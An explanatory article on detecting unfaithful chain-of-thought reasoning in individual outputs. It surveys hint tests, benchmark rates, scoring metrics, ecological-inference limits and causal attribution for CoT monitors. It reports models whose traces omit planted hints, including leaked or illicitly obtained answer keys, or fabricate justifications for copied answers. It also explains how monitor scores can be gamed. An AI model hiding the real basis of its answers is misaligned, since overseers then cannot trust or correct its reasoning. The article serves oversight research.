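# Detecting Unfaithful Reasoning in Single Outputs Rather Than Benchmark Averages

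## What unfaithful reasoning is, and how a detector is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might first work out the third side, 13 cm, and then add the three lengths to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves answers to problems with several stages, and developers now train some models to produce long traces. An output is the trace and final answer from one run of a model on one prompt.

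A trace is unfaithful when the reasoning it lays out is not what produced the model's answer. Traces read like records of how the model reached its answer, and many people treat them that way. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using such traces present them as a way of interpreting the model.

The usual definition of faithfulness predates prompting models to reason step by step. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because readers will act on it.

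Correctness is a separate property from faithfulness. Suppose the question is what a £40 ticket costs after a 15% discount. A model that multiplies 40 by 0.85, shows this in its trace and answers £34 is correct and faithful. If the model instead copies £34 from an answer key in the prompt while its trace shows the same multiplication, the answer is still correct and the trace is just as plausible, but it is unfaithful. A model that confuses per cent with pounds, writes "40 minus 15 is 25" and answers £25 is wrong but faithful, because the mistake in its trace produced the answer. If the key wrongly gives £36 and the model copies it, inventing a £2 booking fee in the trace to justify it, the output is wrong and unfaithful. A trace that consists of "this looks like a puzzle I have seen, so 34" is a poor argument, but it is faithful if recall produced the answer.

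The two traces that end in £34 by multiplication are identical word for word, so only the prompt or the model's inner workings could distinguish them. This is roughly why Jacovi and Goldberg held that human readers can judge plausibility but not faithfulness.

Definitions differ on whether a faithful trace must also be sound reasoning. Barez and colleagues require it to be, which would make the £25 trace unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of outputs that human annotators labelled one at a time, does not. That seems the better choice for anyone checking outputs, because a wrong but faithful trace lets a reader find the mistake. In this collection, annotators judged the trace unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%). A wrong answer is therefore only weak evidence of an unfaithful trace, since nearly half the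 wrong answers had faithful ones.

### The hint test

Nobody can yet see the full process by which a large model arrives at an answer, so researchers plant a cause themselves and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this procedure in detail, and it has four steps.

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model without any hint, and record the answer and the trace.
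2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a different option, for instance a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Compare the answers. If the answer has moved to the hinted option, count the hint as an influence on that output. Set all other outputs aside.
4. Read the trace of each influenced output. If it acknowledges the hint, label the output faithful, and if not, unfaithful.

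The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced outputs whose traces acknowledge the hint. The reader in step 4 is usually a judge, a language model prompted to give a verdict on the trace. A trace can mention a hint in passing, so Young's judges had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. Young's hints also included a false claim that the model had picked the option in an earlier conversation, an answer key inside a metadata tag, and a note that the key came from unauthorised access to a database.

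Step 3 leaves more than half of hinted runs without a verdict, because Young's hints changed the answer in only 20% to 45% of them on average, depending on the model.

Step 4 is the disputed one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace has to compress a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences, and that a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. On three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of influenced outputs unfaithful. When they replaced the traces in those outputs with three dots, more than a fifth of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one setting, so those traces had some effect on the answers. They also drew 128 samples for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 influenced samples mentioned the professor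 came close to 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints buried in metadata or formatting, drawing more samples barely raised the chance of a mention.

The resampling result is better evidence about the models than about any one trace. If fifteen traces leave out the professor and the sixteenth mentions him, a reader who received one of the fifteen still has an explanation that omits what changed the answer. Still, given the objection, a hint-test label means only that the trace did not acknowledge one known influence. The trace might be accurate about everything else.

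### The first results were rates

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased prompts in ways a reader could easily miss, such as always putting the correct option in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, that accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a suite of tasks, and that the traces never mentioned the ordering.

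Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the trace instead of the prompt. They sampled 100 traces per question, cut each one off after every sentence or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues noted that an unchanged answer does not prove the trace unfaithful. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that on an easy question, such as which language most people in Paris speak, the trace and the answer can both accurately reflect something the model had available from the start.

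In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the hint test on models trained to produce long reasoning traces. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the outputs that the hint influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

All three studies report rates over many questions, as does most later work. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The rate also depends on how the outputs are judged. For Qwen3.5-27B, a single judge put it at 68.3%, while a combination of keyword rules and a panel of judges put it at 98.9%. Both methods judged the same outputs,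 so they must have disagreed on at least three in ten of them.

Models also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and then the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered no to both. For one version its trace compared hemispheres, and for the other it dismissed the comparison as meaningless for places so far apart. Across 4,834 pairs, the share that met the paper's criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The method judges each pair as a whole, using 20 answers and the model's general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. Someone who saw only one of the traces might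 find it sensible.

### The decision about one output

Someone who sees one trace alone is in the position that Shen and colleagues formalise. Write *q* for the question and *C* = (*c*₁, …, *c*ₜ) for the steps of the trace. A detector is a function

*f*: (*q*, *C*) → {0, 1},

where 1 means that the trace is unfaithful and 0 that it is faithful. Some detectors produce a score, and a cut-off then turns the score into a 0 or a 1. Either way the result is a per-output flag. The model's actual reasoning is missing from the inputs because nobody can observe it, and for the same reason no direct ground truth exists against which to score *f*. Studies make do with substitutes, chiefly planted hints and human labels.

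A monitor, meaning any system that examines outputs while a model is in use, must decide whether to let each output through, hold it or send it to a person. A benchmark rate is the share of outputs judged unfaithful over a whole set of questions. An operator who knows only that a model hides the hint in 30% of influenced cases has no basis for holding one output rather than another. The 30% figure also does not predict the share in ordinary use, because the hint test counts only outputs that a planted hint has swayed.

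Access to the raw trace is a separate difficulty. No setting returns it for current Claude models, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but these summaries are off by default on recent models. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Chen and colleagues tested, returned its full trace, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

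An outside reader of a summary cannot tell whether the model or the summariser left something out. The final answer is a poor substitute for the full trace. By a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the traces in Young's influenced outputs but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. So for the leading closed models, checking full traces falls largely to the companies that built them, while anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read everything it writes.

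### Scoring a detector

In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 20 are known to be unfaithful and 80 faithful. A detector flags 25 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Faithful | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of outputs that are unfaithful, here 20%. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of unfaithful outputs that the detector flags, here 15 of 20 (75%). The false positive rate is the share of faithful outputs that it flags, here 10 of 80 (12.5%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unfaithful, here 15 of 25 (60%). A person who receives a flag cares mostly about precision, which depends on the base rate. The true and false positive rates are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they do not change with the base rate as long as the kinds of outputs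 within each row stay the same.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to detectors that give scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful output scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 20 unfaithful and 80 faithful outputs in the table form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the flag is the only score, the unfaithful output scores higher in 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs and ties in 500, so the AUROC is (1,050 + 250) / 1,600, or about 0.81. AUROC does not depend on the base rate either. Because it covers every cut-off, a high AUROC does not guarantee few false alarms at the one an operator uses.

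Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, here 85%. A detector that never flagged anything would still reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. With 25% of outputs flagged and 20% unfaithful, random flags would match the labels in 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57, compared with 0 for the detector that never flags anything.

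F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. Shen and colleagues report accuracy, kappa and F1, and use F1 for their main comparison. F1 needs careful interpretation because a detector that flags every output has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate. Such a detector would have an F1 of 0.33 on these 100 outputs. On a set where half the outputs were unfaithful, its F1 would be 0.67, the same as that of the detector in the table.

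## Why a benchmark average does not settle a single output

Someone who has a published benchmark rate but no detector may try to infer from the rate whether a particular output is unfaithful. Social scientists have worked on the same problem of inferring individual cases from group figures for about a century, because election and census results usually give totals for areas without showing what each person did.

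### Robinson's reversed correlation

The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic warning in 1950, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. He used 1930 US census figures on the birthplace and literacy of everyone aged ten or over. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was 0.118. When Robinson calculated the correlation from percentages for whole areas instead, it was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across the nine larger census divisions. These correlations were negative because immigrants had mostly settled in states where the native-born could read. A researcher with only the state percentages would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

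The reversal is possible because area percentages come only from totals. They fix how many people in a state were born abroad and how many could not read, but many different counts of people who were both would fit the same totals. Robinson gave an exact equation linking the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is

*r* = η₁η₂*r*ₐ + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) *r*ᵥᵥ,

where *r* is the correlation across all individuals, *r*ₐ the correlation across areas, and *r*ᵥᵥ the average correlation inside areas. Each η measures how strongly one of the two properties clusters by area. It is 0 when every area has the same percentage and 1 when each area is all or nothing. Birthplace and literacy both varied far more inside areas than between them, so the first term was small and nearly all of *r* came from the second, which area percentages do not reveal.

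Even when the two correlations have the same sign, they can differ greatly in size. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 across individuals and 0.946 across the nine divisions. He concluded that one could not substitute for the other.

Comparisons between language models have the same structure. Even if models with longer reasoning traces have higher rates of unfaithfulness, a long trace from any one of them might be no more likely to be unfaithful than a short trace from the same model.

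### What totals do fix

Later writers called the mistake the ecological fallacy, "ecological" because the figures describe people's surroundings. King (1997) writes in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* that Robinson's article led many researchers to avoid area data for whole classes of questions. This was too cautious, because totals do rule some things out. Duncan and Davis worked out which in 1953, and *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) gives Duncan and Davis's limits in a form that applies directly to outputs.

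Let *U* be the share of outputs that are unfaithful and *W* the share that are wrong. Let *p* be the share of wrong outputs that are unfaithful, and *q* the same share among correct outputs. Then

*U* = *Wp* + (1 − *W*)*q*.

A benchmark that reports only *U* and *W* leaves one equation with two unknowns. But *q* must lie between 0 and 1, which confines *p*:

max(0, (*U* + *W* − 1)/*W*) ≤ *p* ≤ min(1, *U*/*W*).

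If 20 of 100 outputs are unfaithful and 30 are wrong, the share of wrong outputs that are unfaithful could be anywhere from 0 to 67%. It is 0 if all 20 unfaithful outputs have correct answers. It is 67%, or 20 of 30, if all 20 have wrong answers, in which case every correct output is faithful. A wrong answer would be evidence of a faithful trace in the first case and of an unfaithful one in the second, but the benchmark's two figures would be the same in both.

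Real totals can be even less informative. Shen and colleagues' annotators judged 389 of 1,183 traces unfaithful, and 393 answers were wrong. From those totals alone, the share of wrong outputs with unfaithful traces could be anything from 0 to 99%. According to the individual labels, it was 52%. Without labels on single outputs, nobody can measure this overlap or tell whether a detector is finding unfaithful traces or just wrong answers.

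Totals for smaller groups narrow the limits. Suppose 50 of the 100 outputs are on mathematics, with 18 unfaithful and 5 wrong, and the other 50 are on history, with 2 unfaithful and 25 wrong. At most 5 mathematics outputs and 2 history outputs can be both unfaithful and wrong, so the upper limit on how many of the 30 wrong outputs are unfaithful falls from 20 to 7, or 23%.

To get a single number instead of a range, we have to make an assumption. The usual one, which Goodman proposed in 1953, is that the rates *p* and *q* are the same in every group, so that a straight line through the groups' totals gives the answer. In the mathematics and history example, that line implies that −36% of wrong outputs are unfaithful. King describes similar results in a 1994 federal case over voting districts in Ohio, where an expert witness estimated that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had voted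 for the Democratic candidate. Of the witness's 23 estimates, 13 were above 100%.

King's method calculates the Duncan-Davis limits for every precinct, then uses a statistical model fitted to all the precincts together to choose a likely value within them. Louisiana records turnout by race, so King could check his estimates of Black turnout in 3,262 precincts, and nearly all were close to the true values. He also warns that no method can work on every dataset, because adding people up destroys information. King thinks that totals contain enough evidence to test most of the assumptions behind such models, but *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) argues that no statistical technique can, and offers only limits on the possible error. Jiang and colleagues also prefer a range. They let each group's rate change linearly with the make-up of the area, which is a weaker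 assumption than Goodman's. In the published version of their paper, this cut the width of the Duncan-Davis range by about 44% on average in the 88% of real datasets that met their conditions, and the narrower range still contained the true value about 99% of the time.

The repair of Robinson's problem has been fairly successful, but it only recovers a rate for a smaller group. King can estimate the share of Black voters in a precinct who turned out, but he can't tell whether a particular one did unless the share is 0% or 100%.

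### Differences between people, and between prompts

Psychologists face a related problem, because a pattern found across people may not hold within one person over time. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with typing. Experienced typists are faster and more accurate, so across people, faster typing goes with fewer errors. But any one typist makes more errors when they speed up.

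Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six datasets in which people had repeatedly reported their moods or had their heart rate measured. They calculated each correlation across people at each of many moments, and across moments for each person. In one sample of 78 people, fear and avoidance had an average correlation of 0.46 across people but only 0.23 within a person. The within-person correlations had a standard deviation of 0.23, so fear and avoidance were hardly related in a fair number of people. In most comparisons, the within-person correlations varied two to four times as much as the correlations across people.

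That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups at different moments consist of the same people, so their correlations were bound to be similar. The paper's comparison of the raw ratings is more seriously flawed. It compares the spread of one person's ratings with the spread of group averages, and averaging over 78 people shrinks the spread about ninefold even if everyone is alike. Still, the differences between individuals do look real. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 in the fear and avoidance correlations, well below the observed 0.23.

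Fisher and colleagues argue that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic, meaning that it is the same for everyone and stable over time. Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that this condition is too strict, because a group result can still apply to individuals once the analysis accounts for how they differ.

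For language models, sampling one prompt repeatedly is the closest equivalent to measuring one person repeatedly. An unfaithfulness rate of 30% could mean that every prompt produces an unfaithful trace 30% of the time, or that 30% of prompts always do and the rest never do. In the first case, no information about the prompt would help determine whether a given trace was unfaithful. In the second, knowing the prompt would be enough, so Adolf and Fried's condition would be easy to meet. Most benchmark rates cannot distinguish these cases. Young, for example, ran each model only once per question and hint, with sampling randomness set to zero.

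### Rates that move when nothing has changed

A benchmark rate also depends on which questions are in the benchmark. If a model's traces are unfaithful on 10% of arithmetic questions and 40% of ethics questions, two tests with different proportions of each will produce different overall rates for the same model.

| | Unfaithful rate | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10% | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
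| Ethics | 40% | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All questions | | 16% | 34% |

The overall rate doubles although the model behaves as before on each type of question. Different mixes of questions can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model with rates of 15% and 45% is worse on both types, but on the first test's mix it would score 21%, which looks better than the first model's 34% on the second test. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data.

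Hint tests are especially prone to this because they count only the outputs that the hint influenced, so a model's behavior partly determines which questions and hints affect its score.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

The clearest evidence on the gap between rates and single outputs comes from *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026). Young used three methods to classify each of the 10,276 influenced traces from his hint tests on 12 models, so only the method of judging changed.

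The simplest classifier counted a trace as faithful if it matched any of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, applied the same patterns first, and three language models then judged the unmatched traces by majority vote. The third used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

Pattern matching gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the pipeline 82.6% and the judge 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because Young's pattern-matching rates for the separate hint types average about 82%. His figures for the pipeline and the judge are consistent throughout, and those are the two he compares in detail.

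| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Material about how the answer is graded | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

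Overall, the pipeline and the judge agreed on 73.1% of traces, but kappa is only 0.28 because both labeled most traces faithful. The models' ranking also depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

Young attributes the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says it also arrives at B. The pipeline classifies the trace as faithful because it mentions the hint. The judge classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis, without saying that the answer depends on the hint. Either standard can be reasonable. A mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present, but checking whether the stated reasons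 are the real ones requires the stricter test. There is good cause for suspicion in these traces because the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint.

This explanation fits the professor's opinion hint well. The pipeline alone called 883 traces faithful and the judge alone called only 2 faithful, as expected if the pipeline applied a looser version of the judge's standard. The explanation fits the other hint types less well. A trace that acknowledges depending on a hint should also mention it, yet across all hint types the judge called 722 traces faithful that the pipeline did not. Some of these traces may refer to the hint indirectly. In Young's example, a trace describes an answer as fitting "the expected format", which the judge counted as a reference to the metadata. Others may be mistakes by either classifier, and the pipeline's judges were given only the first 4,000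 characters of each trace. Young cannot say how many are mistakes without human labels for comparison.

The hints about grading are the most instructive, because there the two rates nearly match.

| | Judge: faithful | Judge: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,968 | 313 | 2,281 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 230 | 318 | 548 |
| Total | 2,198 | 631 | 2,829 |

The classifiers disagree on 313 + 230 = 543 traces, about 19%. Their totals still give similar rates, 80.6% and 77.7%, because most of the disagreements cancel out. A paper that reported only those rates would seem to show that the choice of classifier hardly matters. This is Robinson's problem again, with classifiers in place of census questions. By the Duncan-Davis reasoning, the same totals would fit anywhere from 83 to 1,179 disagreements, or 3% to 42% of the traces.

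### What disagreement does to a detector's score

Every detector is scored against somebody's labels, so disagreement between labellers limits what the score can mean. We can estimate the size of this effect in Young's data by treating the judge's verdicts as the labels and the pipeline as the detector under test. Over all the traces, the judge called 3,115 unfaithful and the pipeline flagged 1,791, with 1,069 in common. The pipeline would therefore have a precision of 60%, a recall of 34% and an F1 of 0.44, which is lower than the 0.47 a detector would get by flagging every trace. The pipeline may still be good at detecting traces that never mention the hint, but scoring it against these labels would not show that.

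Random labelling mistakes can distort a detector's score even when everyone uses the same definition of unfaithfulness. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are truly unfaithful, and a labeller mislabels 10% of the unfaithful outputs and 10% of the faithful ones. The labels then mark 26 outputs as unfaithful, 18 of them correctly. A perfect detector would flag the 20 truly unfaithful outputs and appear to have a recall of 69% and a kappa of 0.72. A detector that repeated all the labeller's mistakes would get a perfect score on both measures. When the detector and the labeller are both language models with similar prompts, a high score may partly reflect shared biases.

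Human labels do not remove the difficulty. Young cites work by Gordon and colleagues on detecting toxic comments, in which correcting for disagreement among annotators lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73. Even if annotators agreed on every faithfulness label, the labels would only be a proxy for what caused the answer, which is unobserved.

A detector's score is easiest to interpret alongside the level of agreement between two independent labellers on the same outputs. If the labellers reach a kappa of 0.4, a detector that reaches 0.4 with one of them agrees with that labeller about as well as the other labeller does. A detector that reaches 0.8 has probably learned that labeller's standard, which is useful only if the operator wants that standard.

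### What averages are good for

Benchmark rates are still useful for questions about groups, such as how models compare. Under both of Young's main classifiers, Seed-1.6-Flash comes last, at 37.1% and 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is in the top two. We can conclude that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledges hints more often than Seed-1.6-Flash without settling the definition of faithfulness. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two classifiers is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

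Averages are also useful for tracking change, such as between two versions of a model. Mistakes that fall equally in both directions cancel out over thousands of traces, as they largely did for the grading hints, so a classifier too unreliable to judge one output may still detect a shift in the rate. A constant bias also matters little if it affects both versions alike. The comparison works only if the questions, hints and classifier stay the same. If Young had weighted his five hint types equally, the judge's overall rate would have been 63.3% instead of 69.7%, with the same verdicts. The published confidence interval for the judge's rate, 68.8% to 70.6%, covers only sampling error. Switching to the pipeline changes the rate by 12.9 points, so Young recommends reporting a range across classifiers.

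A benchmark rate can serve as a prior for a single output, meaning an estimate made before anyone looks at that output. By the judge's labels, the chance that a trace is unfaithful is 46% if a professor's opinion swayed the answer and 22% if a grading hint did. Evidence from the trace then updates that figure. A detector that flags 75% of unfaithful outputs and 12.5% of faithful ones multiplies the odds by 75/12.5 = 6 whenever it raises a flag. Because the benchmark rates differ, the same flag raises the 46% to 84% but the 22% to only 63%.

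It is hard to choose which rate to start from. Take an output in which Qwen3.5-27B followed the professor hint. The judge found 32% of that model's traces unfaithful, but 46% of the traces for that hint. A narrower group, such as that model's traces with that hint, would usually give a more relevant prior, but it contains fewer traces. In ordinary use nobody has planted a hint, so an operator does not know what swayed the answer, or whether anything did, and cannot tell which of these groups the output resembles.

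## Whether the cause of one answer can be identified

In a hint test, the experimenter plants the influence and so knows what to look for, but a single output still may not show whether the hint produced the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a program called a sampler uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. If a model picks option C in a quarter of its runs without a hint, some of its C answers after a hint towards C might have occurred without the hint.

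In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from this that nobody can attribute an individual output to an intervention, such as a hint, unless the behaviour never occurs without the intervention. They ran each question many times with and without the intervention, and scored a monitor on all the runs together.

### Why a changed answer is weak proof

The usual hint test compares one run without the hint to one run with it, so some of the answer changes counted as the hint's influence are due to chance.

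Removing the randomness does not solve the problem, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. With sampling randomness set to zero, as in Young's tests, a model always writes the most probable token. A changed answer then shows that the model would have answered differently without the hint, but not that it treated the hint as a reason. Adding a sentence slightly shifts the probabilities, which can change the token the model writes when two are almost tied. The trace then continues from a different token and may reach a different answer, even if the model ignored what the sentence said.

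Rerunning the model without the hint but with the same random seed, the number that fixes the sampler's sequence of draws, has a similar problem. Two seeds can produce identical traces with the hint, but only one of them may produce a different answer when the hint is removed. The test would then label one trace as influenced by the hint and the identical trace as uninfluenced.

Experimenters could estimate how many answer changes are accidental by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence and counting how many answers change to the option the hint had pointed to. They could use this estimate to correct a benchmark rate, but not to identify which changes were accidental.

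### When the hint is used but not needed

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model gives the hinted answer in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% of runs with it. The total effect is the difference, 0.60. Dividing this by 0.85 gives the minimum attributable share, 0.71, which means that at least 71% of the hinted answers would not have occurred without the hint.

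The example also specifies what happens inside the model, which no real experiment can observe. The model follows the hint in 80% of runs. Independently of that, its own reasoning would lead to the same answer in 25% of runs. Out of 100 runs with the hint, this gives:

| | Would reach the answer anyway | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Does not follow it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
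| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The model gives the hinted answer in 85 of 100 runs. In the other 15, it neither follows the hint nor reaches that answer by itself. In 60 of the 85 runs (71%), the answer would have been different without the hint, but the model followed the hint in 80 of them (94%).

The gap comes from the 20 runs in the top left cell, where the model used the hint but would have given the same answer without it. Changing the answer and being used to reach it are both ordinary senses of "cause". Someone who wants to know whether hints are changing a model's decisions needs the 71%. For faithfulness, the 94% seems more relevant, because a trace that leaves out a hint the model followed misdescribes how the model got its answer, even if the model could have got there without help.

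The 94% cannot be calculated from the 25% and the 85%, and Bürger and colleagues show why with a medical case. A model always reaches the right diagnosis when the prompt includes a certain laboratory value, and reaches it half the time when the value is missing, so the minimum attributable share is 50%. When the value is included, the model might rely on it every time, or only half the time and on other evidence otherwise. The two rates would be the same either way.

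### Excess cases and the probability of necessity

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with disease. In 1988 Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished the excess fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure, from the etiologic fraction, the share in which the exposure contributed to the disease. Suppose someone develops lung cancer at 60 because of smoking but would otherwise have developed it at 75. A study that counts cases up to age 80 would find no excess case, although smoking contributed. Greenland and Robins pointed out that calculating the etiologic fraction from disease rates requires assumptions about the biology. Similarly, inferring the cause of one answer from how often a model follows hints would require assumptions about how the model computes its answers.

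The 71% is only a minimum even for the narrower question of whether the answer would have been different. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the full range in 2000. They used the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the treatment, given that the treatment and the outcome both happened. Let *p*₀ be the rate of the hinted answer without the hint and *p*₁ the rate with it. When *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀,

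(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁).

With 25% and 85%, the range is 0.71 to 0.88. The reasoning is the same as for the Duncan-Davis limits. Out of 100 possible runs, 25 would give the answer without the hint and 85 would give it with the hint, so between 10 and 25 runs would give it either way. If 25 would, the hint made the difference in the other 60 of the 85, or 71%. If only 10 would, it made the difference in 75, or 88%. The higher figure requires the hint to stop the model from giving the answer in 15 runs where it would otherwise have done so, perhaps because the model treated the hint as a trap.

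These limits hold only if the experimenter decides which runs get the hint and keeps the model, the sampling settings and the way of checking answers the same. They allow for the hint sometimes steering the model away from the answer it suggests. If we assume this never happens, the probability of necessity is exactly 0.71. The 94% falls outside the range because it includes runs in which the model used the hint without needing it.

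An operator who knew both rates could therefore say that any one hinted answer has a 71% to 88% chance of depending on the hint. That might be good enough as a starting estimate, but labeling every such output as caused by the hint would be wrong for between 12% and 29% of them. The range narrows to 100% when *p*₀ is zero, which is the exception that Guan and colleagues allowed.

### Scoring a monitor without labels

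If nobody knows which of the 85 outputs depended on the hint, nobody can count how many of those a monitor catches. *Monitoring Monitorability* sets a weaker requirement. Since at least 71% of the hinted answers depend on the hint, a good monitor should flag at least 71% of them. Let *f* be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and *R* the minimum attributable share. Then

minimal-criterion true positive rate = min(1, *f*/*R*).

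A monitor that flags 60 of the 85 gets full marks. The 60 could be exactly the outputs that depended on the hint, but they could also include all 25 that did not, along with only 35 that did. Fu and colleagues proved that the monitor's true recall on the outputs that depended on the hint lies between

max(0, (*f* + *R* − 1)/*R*) and min(1, *f*/*R*).

The true recall could be from 58% to 100%, so the minimal-criterion rate is the most favourable value consistent with the data. OpenAI researchers published equivalent limits in the same month.

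The full measure also penalises some false alarms. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) multiplies the minimal-criterion rate by √(*n*₀*n*₁), where *n*₀ is the share of runs without the hint that the monitor leaves unflagged, and *n*₁ is the same share among runs that had the hint but gave an answer other than the hinted one. A monitor that flags runs at random would therefore score badly.

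The formula does not penalise wrong flags among the 85 hinted answers. A monitor could check whether the prompt contains a hint and whether the answer matches it, then flag 71% of the matching outputs at random. It would get a perfect score, but its flags would not help the operator decide which of those outputs to hold. The measure depends on how often a monitor flags outputs in each group of runs, but a per-output monitor also has to flag the right ones.

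Bürger and colleagues distrust the false-alarm terms as well. A hint can push a model towards an answer other than the hinted one, so a run that ended on a different answer may not be a true negative. In runs without a hint, a monitor can score well just by checking whether the trace mentions one. They report only the minimal-criterion rate. To guard against a judge that returns too many positives, they compared its verdicts with their own on about 500 labels and found 93% to 95% agreement.

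The approach works better as a measure of models. Fu and colleagues calculated two scores out of 100 for each model by multiplying the upper and lower limits on recall by *n*₁. With GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, the scores averaged over 12 tasks were 75.9 and 69.4 for Qwen3.5-4B, and 45.8 and 36.6 for Mistral Small 3.2-24B. Even the higher Mistral score is well below the lower Qwen score. On a single task, however, the two scores can change in opposite directions. After one kind of training meant to make Qwen3.5-4B disclose such influences, its upper score on logic questions with planted answers rose by 12.45 points and its lower score fell by 6.22.

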